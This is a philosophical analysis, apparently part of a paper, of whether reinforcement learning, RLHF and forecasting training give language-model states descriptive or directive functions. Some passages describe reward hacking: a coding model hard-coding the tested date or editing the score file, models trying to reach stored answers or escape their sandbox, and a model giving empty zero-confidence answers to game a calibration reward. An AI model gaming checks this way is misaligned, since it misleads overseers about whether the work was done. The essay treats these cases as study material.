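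A clearer example would be a model that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall in Canberra and is rewarded according to a rain gauge. The gauge might be faulty, but its reading normally depends on the rain and not on what anyone thinks. If it rains when everyone expected a dry day, the reward favours the forecast of rain. Training could then keep a state because it carries information about the weather, and the claim that the state tracks people's opinions would be much less plausible.

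Rewards of this kind avoid the problem of mistaken raters, at least where the check measures the fact itself. They would not satisfy Cojocariu, since the model still receives only text and a number, and has no experience of rain. They also don't change the direction of fit in this example. The state that tracks the weather is still descriptive, because the model doesn't cause the rain.

### Where the positions differ

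Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate by whether a model's words refer to the world and what makes them refer. "Inferential" meaning is made up of relations between expressions, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. The table lists the five positions Søgaard finds in the literature, followed by Søgaard's own. The last column adds the works that fit each position most closely.

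| Position | Base models refer? | Chatbots refer? | Closest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no meaning, only patterns of words | No | No | *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* |
| There is inferential meaning only | No | No | Cojocariu |
| Internal structure that resembles the world's gives reference | Yes | Yes | None of the works discussed here |
| Links to human communication give reference | Yes | Yes | *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* |
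| Learning from human feedback gives reference | No | Yes | The 2023 draft by Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Internal structure and links to communication both give reference | Yes | Yes | Søgaard |

Søgaard also groups Butlin's 2021 paper with the 2023 draft, though Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified that view. The later version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* no longer fits there, because it argues that pretraining can sometimes be enough. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* doesn't fit any row well, since it takes fine-tuned states to be about people's beliefs. The classification leaves out direction of fit, because it covers only whether words refer and why.

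Søgaard objects to the idea that only chatbots refer. If a base model is already as good as fine-tuning could make it, fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. The model is then identical to a copy that was never fine-tuned, yet on this view only the fine-tuned one refers to the world. Because developers constantly copy and back up models, Søgaard thinks this quickly leads to absurd results.

Any theory that bases functions on history allows identical things to have different functions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for models with identical parameters. Copying poses little problem for them, since a copy made after fine-tuning can inherit the original's history. DPO also makes Søgaard's case less likely than it sounds. DPO compares a model with its own starting point, so the loss on every pair begins at 0.69 however good the model already is, and training on each pair raises the probability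 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The case could arise with reinforcement learning if every answer the model tried earned the same high reward, so the algorithm did not favour any answer over another. Fine-tuning would then have rewarded the answers the model's states produced without changing those states. Coelho Mollo and Millière could attribute a new function to the states only if rewarding a state's answers without changing the state can count as selecting it.

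## Why training on reward is thought to add directive functions

According to the argument from post-training, some of a model's states have the descriptive function of tracking facts. Proposition (4), that training on reward produces directive functions, needs a different argument, about what a model's outputs bring about. A useful starting point is *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022), a paper about agency. Machine-learning researchers call systems that learn by reinforcement "agents", but they don't use the word for image classifiers or spam filters. Butlin argues that this usage reflects a real difference between the systems, which comes from how they learn.

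### Dretske's conditions for action

Butlin begins with a theory of action from the American philosopher Fred Dretske. For outputs of some type B to be actions, three conditions must hold:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that are correlated with a feature of its environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

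Dretske's theory fits a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird pecks at some and they taste good, it comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske would say the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that this thought governs its behaviour. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must also have some internal state correlated with the season. But the plant didn't learn to respond to that state, so the change of colour isn't an action.

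Butlin objects that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of activity in the trained network is correlated with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserved this connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

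In AlexNet's training, the feedback specifies the correct output, and AlexNet's answer does not affect which picture comes next. The same is true of pretraining, which is why Butlin denies that base models are agents.

### How credit reaches earlier actions

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the picture on the screen and the score, but nobody tells it which move was right. A move may add nothing to the score and still be necessary for reaching a position where high scores are possible. DQN therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error,

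R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward the move has just earned, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the player in a simple game can take either a coin, which earns 2 points and ends the game, or a key, which earns nothing. The key opens a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. Suppose also that all the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system moves each estimate halfway towards its target. The table shows how the estimates change as the system repeatedly takes the key and opens the chest.

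| Games played this way | Estimate for taking the key | Estimate for opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | 9 | 10 |

In the first game, the key gets no credit because the system hasn't yet learned about the chest. In the second game, taking the key leads to a situation with an estimate of 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never rise above 2, so the system now ranks the key higher, although taking the key earns no points.

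Butlin calls a system's behaviour instrumental when the system produces an output because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode. On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to such contributions. The process must use information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and must work to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward.

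Like temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo control meets this condition. The system plays many complete episodes, averages the total reward that followed each action, and favours the actions with higher averages. It never represents which situation an action leads to, but Butlin still counts it as an agent because the effects of its actions influence those averages.

Butlin excludes systems that solve bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, because the choice doesn't change the situation the player faces next. Butlin also excludes a network that learns by supervision to copy DQN's moves. DQN made the moves in the training data because of their instrumental value, but the copying process is insensitive to that value, much as ALVINN's training was insensitive to where its own steering would take the van.

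These histories lead to different standards of success. Learning can give a function to part of a system, but according to Butlin, a whole system has a goal only when learning has shaped its outputs based on their contribution to reward over an episode. A system keeps its goal after developers stop training it and deploy it, so a language model with fixed parameters could still have one.

AI researchers have discussed similar ideas informally. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* suggests that systems seem like agents when they take intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves, and that a pure predictor has no incentive to take such steps beyond a single prediction. Another post, *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, grants that a system's behaviour during reinforcement learning can affect its later training data, but doesn't regard this as strong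 evidence of agency.

Some philosophical accounts rely less on history. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agents is the ability to model what would happen if they acted differently. DQN might fail this test, since it stores values without predicting what its moves will lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such systems can have intentions without planning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment are also capable of something like acting for reasons. The historical account matters most for (4), because selected functions also depend on history.

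### What the policy gradient reinforces

Butlin sets two requirements for a language model to write one word for the sake of later ones. Its outputs must have affected its later inputs during training, and there must have been some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text meets both. In its basic form, the policy gradient, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

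∇J = E[ (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where J is the average reward, R is the reward for one attempt, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The sum runs over the tokens the model wrote, and each term in it is the change in the parameters that would make that token more likely in its context. If R − b is positive, the update makes every token in the attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

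If R − b were always 1, this would be the same update that pretraining makes on a stored document. But here the model wrote the text itself, and the weight on the update depends on how well the attempt turned out.

Suppose a program crashes whenever it reads an invoice dated 29 February, and a model makes eight attempts to repair it. Two succeed and earn a reward of 1 each, so the baseline is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. In both successes and two of the failures, the model reproduced the crash before changing anything. The total weight on that step is 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, so the model will do it more often. In one success and three failures, the model pointlessly listed the same folder twice. The total weight on that step is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, so the model will do it about as often as before.

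The policy gradient reinforces every step in a successful attempt, whether or not the step was useful. Useful steps are reinforced more over many attempts only because they occur more often in the successful ones. This is close to Monte Carlo control, so it should count as sensitive to instrumental value in Butlin's sense. If all eight attempts succeed, the reward minus the baseline (R − b) is zero for each and the model doesn't change, which is the situation Søgaard's objection requires.

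### Replies, reasoning and work with tools

In RLHF on single replies, an episode ends when the model finishes its reply. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so training can favour an opening because of what it allows later in the reply. A reply about a dripping tap might list the tools first so that later steps can refer to them. But training can't favour a reply because it led to a better conversation, since the next prompt doesn't depend on the last reply.

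Whether this makes the model an agent depends on what counts as one output. The model qualifies if each token is an output, but if each whole reply is one output, RLHF resembles a bandit problem, which Butlin excludes. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's later paper, from 2024, treats each token as an output, while noting that the model is trained on separate prompts rather than conversations. DPO is harder to classify because it trains on stored pairs of replies, so nothing the model writes during an update affects what it reads next.

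On the weaker reading, RLHF on single replies is enough for (4). Training can keep a state because it led the model to write something that scored well. The fixed-target argument rules this out for pretraining. However, the state's function may only be to produce a certain kind of text.

Task reward on long chains of reasoning provides clearer cases of instrumental behaviour. A model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and a program may check only the answer. Suppose the model solves 3x + 7 = 25, gets x = 6 and then substitutes 6 back into the equation. The substitution isn't rewarded directly. It is reinforced only because attempts that include it more often end in a correct answer. A state that makes the model check its work could therefore have the function of bringing about a correct answer, although the model still changes only its own text.

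When a model works with tools, what it writes also changes things outside the text. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, describes how its developers trained a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The model could only run commands, and after each one it saw the printed output and whether the command had succeeded. Many tasks came from past changes to public software projects, with tests that fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. An attempt took tens to hundreds of commands. After the agent finished, the environment uploaded the tests and ran them on the final state of the sandbox. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, with no credit for individual steps and no other model acting as a judge.

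*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training and extends it to tool use in more than 150 simulated domains, where the aim was to get the environment into the right state. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this kind of training, in which a model learns from situations that its own actions caused, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates records of what another system did.

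The update also treats the model's commands differently from the computer's responses. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) excludes those responses from the loss, so the reward adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote. A model pretrained on a transcript of the same session would learn to predict both the commands and the responses. In training on reward, the responses matter only because they help the model choose what to do next.

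This training provides the best case for directive functions that concern something other than text. Suppose a state leads the model to run a command that repairs the program. The repaired program then passes the tests, and the reward strengthens the state. The repair therefore helps explain why the model has that state.

The link between any one state and the outcome can be weak, though. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that when the only reward comes at the end, longer interactions make it harder to assign credit. Developers often respond by rewarding intermediate steps, which may help the model learn but also changes what training selects for. If a model earns reward for each correctly formed command, training can keep a state because it produces such commands, whether or not they repair anything.

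A model's skill at multi-step work also does not reliably show how it was trained. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that training on software repair without an agent's loop of commands and responses also made models better at repair within such a loop. A model could therefore work well as an agent even if training never rewarded it for the effects of its commands.

### From a goal to a directive state

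Even if a coding model has the goal of repairing programs, it doesn't follow that any state inside it directs it to repair them. Butlin's argument about functions and goals applies to whole systems and doesn't address representations. In the forum discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one contributor points out that corporations seem to achieve long-term goals that the components doing the work don't want to achieve, and that software agents built around language models may do the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module or the whole loop of tool use.

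DQN has an obvious candidate for a directive state, since its highest action value determines its next move. These values are partly descriptive, because they estimate future reward and can be too high. But in the slides for a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation. A language model doesn't need such values for the policy gradient to work, because it outputs only the probabilities of tokens. The reward can't serve as the directive state either, because it changes the network's parameters only after the network has processed the input.

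*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning usually separates a descriptive part, which represents the situation, from a prescriptive part, the reward function. When developers train a coding model, the reward function is a set of tests outside the model. The model might therefore contain descriptions of the program and many triggers, but no state that represents the repaired program.

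Butlin gives the example of a driver who turns left at a junction only because of past conditioning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes a learner that represents both that turning left leads to Cedar Street and how desirable Cedar Street is. Both turn left, but if roadworks block the turn, only the second has a reason to look for another way to Cedar Street. A coding model could resemble the conditioned driver at every step, opening a certain file in response to an error message and rerunning the program after an edit. Training would have kept each response because of its effects, so each would have a directive function on the weaker reading, but none would meet Ward's requirement of flexibility.

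There is good reason to doubt that triggers are enough. Researchers trained DQN separately on each game, so its input never had to include the goal. But *Rufus-Air* trained one model on about 4,000 tasks, each with its own written description. The same crash can need different repairs, because one user may want the program to accept invoices dated 29 February and another may want it to reject them with a clear message. To earn reward reliably, the model has to carry information about the requested outcome from the task description to commands it writes much later. If training kept a state because it carried this information and so led to the requested outcome, the state meets Millikan's definition of a directive representation.

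Such a state can describe the user's request and also direct action, just as a blueprint records what an architect wanted and still directs the builders. This is a reply to the objection that the state only describes the request, and that a general habit of doing what users ask produces the action. Shea's test also supports treating the state as directive, because the state contributes to success by getting the program to accept the date and would be pointless if the program already accepted it. If the state also has the function of recording what the user asked for, it is a two-way representation.

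Whether the state is flexible enough for Ward is an empirical question. The developers of Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 randomised the names of tools and their parameters so that the model would rely less on memorised formats. A trigger that depended on one tool's name would often fail in this training, so the training should favour states that can reach an outcome through different commands. But a large collection of triggers that respond to tool descriptions might succeed as often, so researchers can't use success rates to distinguish the two. They would have to find a candidate state, block the usual repair, perhaps by making the file read-only, and see whether the same state led the model to another solution.

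Such a state could be directive without being a desire. The slides on Butlin's 2024 paper describe Radioman, the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees no value in doing so. Butlin concludes that a desire must help cause actions that suit a goal, have a place in practical reasoning, and come from a process that tends to make the agent's desires coherent.

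### Working code, passing tests or reward

If a coding model has a directive state, the state might direct it to make the program work, to make the tests pass or to earn reward. In most training runs these outcomes occur together, so it is hard to tell which one the state is directed at. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) describes the same difficulty for Dretske's theory. A bird learns to snap at something that is a housefly, a fly, prey and a small, dark, moving speck. All of these properties correlate with getting food, and reinforcement learning is sensitive only to such correlations, so it doesn't settle which of them the bird's state represents.

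The candidates for the coding model differ in unusual cases, such as those in the last three rows of this table, which again uses the invoices from 29 February.

| What the model does | Program works | Tests pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the rule for leap years | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Makes an exception for the one date in the tests | No | Yes | 1 |
| Corrects the rule, but the tests contain a mistake | Yes | No | 0 |
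| Changes the file that stores the score | No | No | 1 |

Researchers often treat all goals as the maximisation of some reward, a convention that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions. Butlin's account also makes promoting reward central to having a goal. Even if a system's goal is to promote reward, reward need not be the content of each of its states. It might seem the natural choice because it fits every row, but it explains why training kept any state it favoured, so it does not identify what this particular state contributes that others do not.

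"Earn reward" would be a better candidate if training had often included cases like the last row and some state had helped the model work out how its attempts were scored and act accordingly. Developers try to avoid this. For example, *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* subtracted points when the model tried to get at the stored correct answer or escape its workspace.

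The choice between "make the program work" and "make the tests pass" is closer, and it resembles the problem of mistaken raters. In Rufus-Air's training, the tests alone determine the reward, so a program that works but fails a faulty test gets no reward. But the environment uploads the tests only at the end, so the model can't read them while it works and has to infer from the task description what the program ought to do. This favours "make the program work", because a state that helps with thousands of different tasks probably does so mostly by getting programs to do what the user asked, which in turn makes the tests pass.

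If the model can read the tests, training might also keep a state that leads the model to treat the test inputs as special cases. That state would earn reward without making the program work, so its content would be closer to "make the tests pass". The same model could contain both states, so it may be a mistake to look for a coding model's single goal.

Buckner avoids relying on past reinforcement by tying content to the errors a system can detect and learn to correct. The theory is about representations of how things are, but one could extend it to directives. A directive's content would then be an outcome whose absence the model can detect and do something about. During a task, a coding model can detect that a program still crashes or that a test it has run still fails, but it usually can't detect its reward, which counts against "earn reward" as the content. The extended theory doesn't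 separate the other two candidates when the model uses tests to find out whether the program works. Shea would also reject the requirement that the model can detect failure, since on Shea's view a directive state doesn't need a check on its own success.

### Robots

SayCan, a robotic system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction into simple behaviours that the robot can carry out. In their 2023 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière asked whether SayCan's prompt, which contains examples of the task, could give the language model a world-involving function. They thought this was debatable because the prompt specifies goals instead of requiring factual accuracy, and they remarked that goals have a different direction of fit from factual statements.

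The remark is about goals in a prompt and doesn't imply that SayCan's language model has directive states. It also shows how closely their argument was tied to accuracy, since a goal can be about the world just as much as a factual statement can. The real obstacle, which they also point out, is that the developers didn't train the language model on the robot's successes and failures. If the robot drops a sponge, the language model is just as likely to suggest the same steps next time.

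Vision-language-action models, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, are trained further to turn images and instructions into movements. In the later text of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training plausibly gives internal states new roles that depend on physical success. Much of their explanation still concerns description. They say that training selects states for carrying information about features of the world that matter for handling objects, such as a cup's position. Their later post goes further by discussing the choice of actions that change the world, with Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples.

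But the data they list for these newer models include "action trajectories", which are records of movements. If a model learns only by predicting recorded movements, the fixed-target argument applies to it, and getting the cup onto a shelf can't be the reason training keeps a state. For that, the robot would have to move its own arm, and the update would have to depend on where the cup ended up. A state kept for this reason would resemble the monkey's grasping state and meet Ward's test if it could also get the cup there from different starting positions. The case for directive states is therefore stronger in a coding model rewarded for programs it repaired than in a robot that has only learned to copy movements.

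## When the training method and the success condition come apart

A coding model rewarded for repairing programs differs from a base model in both its training algorithm and its success condition. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, and they counted an output as successful if it repaired the program rather than if it matched a text. If direction of fit depends on the algorithm, reinforcement learning should give a model directive functions even when the reward is for accurate prediction, whereas if it depends on the success condition, training with that reward should give the model only descriptive functions. Several recent training methods separate these two possibilities, though their developers tried them for other reasons.

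### Rewarding a model for predicting text

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to the pretraining task itself. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes out reasoning about what might come next, and then guesses. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the actual continuation and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training does not penalize it for drifting from the model it started as. The texts were 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and training used only the tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict.

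The starting model had 14 billion parameters and already wrote out its reasoning on other tasks. The table shows how often it chose the right next token before and after this training.

| Model and method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

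The guess has the same success condition as in pretraining. If the next word in the document is "size", nothing the model writes can change that, so a state with the content "the next word is 'size'" is descriptive even though reinforcement learning produced it.

The reasoning is different, because the model writes it and reads it before guessing. Suppose some state leads the model to list common phrases first, and the lists make its guesses more accurate. Training can then keep the state because it led the model to write those lists, which makes the state directive on the weaker reading. A reward for describing a text correctly can therefore produce both descriptive and directive functions.

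The reasoning may not have helped much in practice. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, applied the method to another model and found that the model could predict nearly half of the supposedly hard tokens without any reasoning. Training rewarded the reasoning even in these cases, and over time the reasoning shrank to a few repetitive templates. Ordinary supervised training on the same texts, mixed with examples of long reasoning, used less than a sixtieth of the computation. After a final stage of task reward, it also led to a higher average score on six mathematics benchmarks, 67.4 compared with 64.2.

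The reward also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose that texts like this one continue with "size" 60% of the time and "strength" 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that guessed in those proportions would receive Dong and colleagues' reward 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always guessed "size" would receive it 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards always guessing "size", and its probabilities come to reflect how often it will make each guess, not how likely each word is. A related method, *RLP* (2025), avoids this by rewarding the reasoning for how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token.

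### Making the answer fit the forecast

If developers reward a model only for correct answers, a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and the model tends to become overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had a model answer each question and then state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward was

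R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for the distance between a stated probability and what happened. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, a model rewarded only for correctness reached 63.0% accuracy, but its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 0.37. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03.

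A model's stated confidence is supposed to match the chance that its answer is correct, but the model can produce that match by changing the answer as well as the confidence. Stated confidence is therefore a less clear case of description than it looks. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and rewarded it only for calibration, it began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect while its accuracy fell to zero.

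If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports p, the expected reward for calibration alone is −p(1 − p). Adding the reward for correctness brings the total expected reward to p². The last column of the table replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Calibration only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
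|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the reward measures only calibration, no answer earns more than one that is certain to be wrong. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer still earns more than an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a simple game where the model had to predict a random draw from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fall into this behavior and reached 59.5% accuracy.

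Anscombe's detective could guarantee a perfect record in a similar way, by stopping the shopper from buying anything and handing in a blank sheet. A reward for matching can be earned by changing either of the two things that have to match, so the same reward can select both descriptive and directive states. In the collapsed model, a state that sets the confidence to 0 would work just as well if it only detected that the answer was worthless, so it is descriptive by Shea's test. A state that makes the answer worthless is directive because it contributes by producing that result.

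Damani and colleagues also applied the calibration reward only to the last part of the output, where the model analyses its answer and states its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08. The reward formula was the same as in the collapsed model, but the model no longer received credit for making its answers easier to assess. To work out the direction of fit, then, one needs to know the formula for success, what the model's outputs could change, and whether those changes earned it credit.

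### Forecasts of real events

A model that forecasts an election can't improve its score by changing who wins. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on this kind of task, using 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and news headlines from before each forecast's date. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, so a forecast of 50% always earned a reward of −0.25. They got their best result, an average Brier score of 0.190, by adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and combining seven forecasts for each test question. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market's own prices scored 0.151.

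Later work found larger gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with the logarithmic score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training a model on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score. The training raised the model from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

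The success condition in these cases suggests a descriptive function, as it did for the model that forecast rain in Canberra. *Future-as-Label* emphasises that the outcomes are independent of the model, but also denies that the method is simply supervised training, because the model tries out different lines of reasoning and receives credit only after the event. These points are compatible, because the forecast can be descriptive while the states that steer the reasoning are directive.

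The training method and the success condition are easier to separate when the model has to find its own evidence. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model searches the web, forecasts events due the next day, and learns from the outcomes once they are known. The loss covers the model's search queries but not the search results, as in the training of coding agents.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) divides a forecaster's error into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose everything published so far supports an 80% chance that a candidate will win, but the articles the model found support only 60%, and the model reports 55%. The information gap is the difference between 80% and 60%, and the reporting gap is the difference between 60% and 55%. The model can close the reporting gap by matching its forecast to the evidence it already has, but it has to find better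 articles to close the information gap.

Training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of the questions had more than two possible outcomes, which tends to raise Brier scores. Ye and colleagues had models make forecasts from one another's evidence and found that training had improved both the searching and the reporting. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also found that a Brier reward changed how a model searched. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, while its average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

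A state that makes the model look for recent polls helps by getting them into the model's input, and would be pointless if they were already there. It is directive by Shea's test, although its function is to change what the model reads, not who wins the election. If developers published the forecasts, the forecasts influenced voters, and training then used the election results, a state could also be selected for changing the outcome. The forecast would then be like the confidence of a model that controls its own answers.

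The details of the algorithm can still affect what training selects for. A common version of the policy gradient divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which forecast training favours. Suppose the candidate's real chance is 80%, and rewards vary twice as much when the candidate loses. The division then halves the weight of the cases where the candidate loses, so training moves the model towards 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100% with the division, and 7.9% were without it. The reward formula was the same both times, so it doesn't fully specify the success condition either.

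### The likeness between the two gradients

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the algorithm settles the direction of fit. Let s be the text so far and x the next token in the document. Pretraining changes the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(x | s). One can rewrite this as a sum over every token a that the model might have chosen:

∇ log π(x | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [1(a = x) / π(a | s)] · ∇ log π(a | s)

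= E[ r(a) ∇ log π(a | s) ], where r(a) = 1(a = x) / π(a | s)

The expression 1(a = x) equals 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other token, so the extra terms in the sum are all zero. The result has the form of a policy gradient in which only the recorded token has a nonzero reward. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives this for pretraining, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) does so for supervised fine-tuning.

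The reward is larger for less likely tokens. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.1, the model would choose it one time in ten and receive a reward of 10 each time. At 0.5, the model would choose it half the time and receive 2. *On the Generalization of SFT* suggests that this weighting is one reason supervised fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues' reward for a correct guess leaves out the weighting, so always guessing the most likely token gives the highest average reward.

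The choices in the formula are only a way of calculating an average, so they don't show that pretraining rewards a model for what it writes. Even if the algorithm drew a token from the model, the next input would still come from the document. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes the same point about supervised fine-tuning, where averaging over the model's choices of token doesn't turn the demonstrations into text that the model wrote. At most, the formula makes pretraining a long series of unconnected one-step choices, similar to the bandit problems that Butlin excludes from agency.

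Conversely, a next-token loss can be combined with a success condition based on results. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes STaR, a method in which a model writes answers, a check discards those that earn no reward, and the model is trained on the rest with the next-token loss. In the invoice example, the model would learn to predict its own two successful repairs. Those repairs are in the training data because they worked, so training can strengthen a state because it led to a working program. Learning to predict text can therefore give a state a directive function.

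The consequences of an output have to influence whether training makes it more likely; it isn't enough that the model wrote it. If a model trained on fresh samples of its own output with nothing discarded, the average update would be zero, because E[∇ log π(y)] = 0 when y comes from π.

Some experiments support the view that the source of the training text matters more than what the algorithm is called. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model forget less of what it could already do than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes this to training on the model's own outputs rather than to using negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that neither the drift penalty nor the weighting by reward is necessary for the effect. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), training with a supervised loss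 on the model's own fresh outputs shortened its reasoning without reducing accuracy, while the same loss on a fixed dataset did much worse. These experiments measured forgetting and efficiency, so they are only indirect evidence about functions.

The stage of training does not determine a model's direction of fit either. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model's success rate after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining.

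### Reading reward as evidence

RLHF raises a harder problem for proposition (4), because one can describe its result as a prediction. Written out in full, with π₀ again standing for the earlier model, its objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible outputs y. To find the best π, define a new set of probabilities

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

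where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof for agents.

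Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas from household chemicals. Before RLHF, the model explains with probability 0.8 and refuses with probability 0.2. The reward model gives 0 to explanations and 1 to refusals, and β is 0.5.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Old probability × exp(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Refuses | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

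The objective is 0.20 if the model doesn't change and about 0.20 if it always refuses, because the penalty then cancels the extra reward. At the new probabilities it is 0.41.

This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a reply is a refusal, and that refusals are 7.39 times as likely as other replies to be good, then learning that the reply is good should raise their estimate to 65%. So we can describe the tuned model as predicting what a reply would be, given that it is good.

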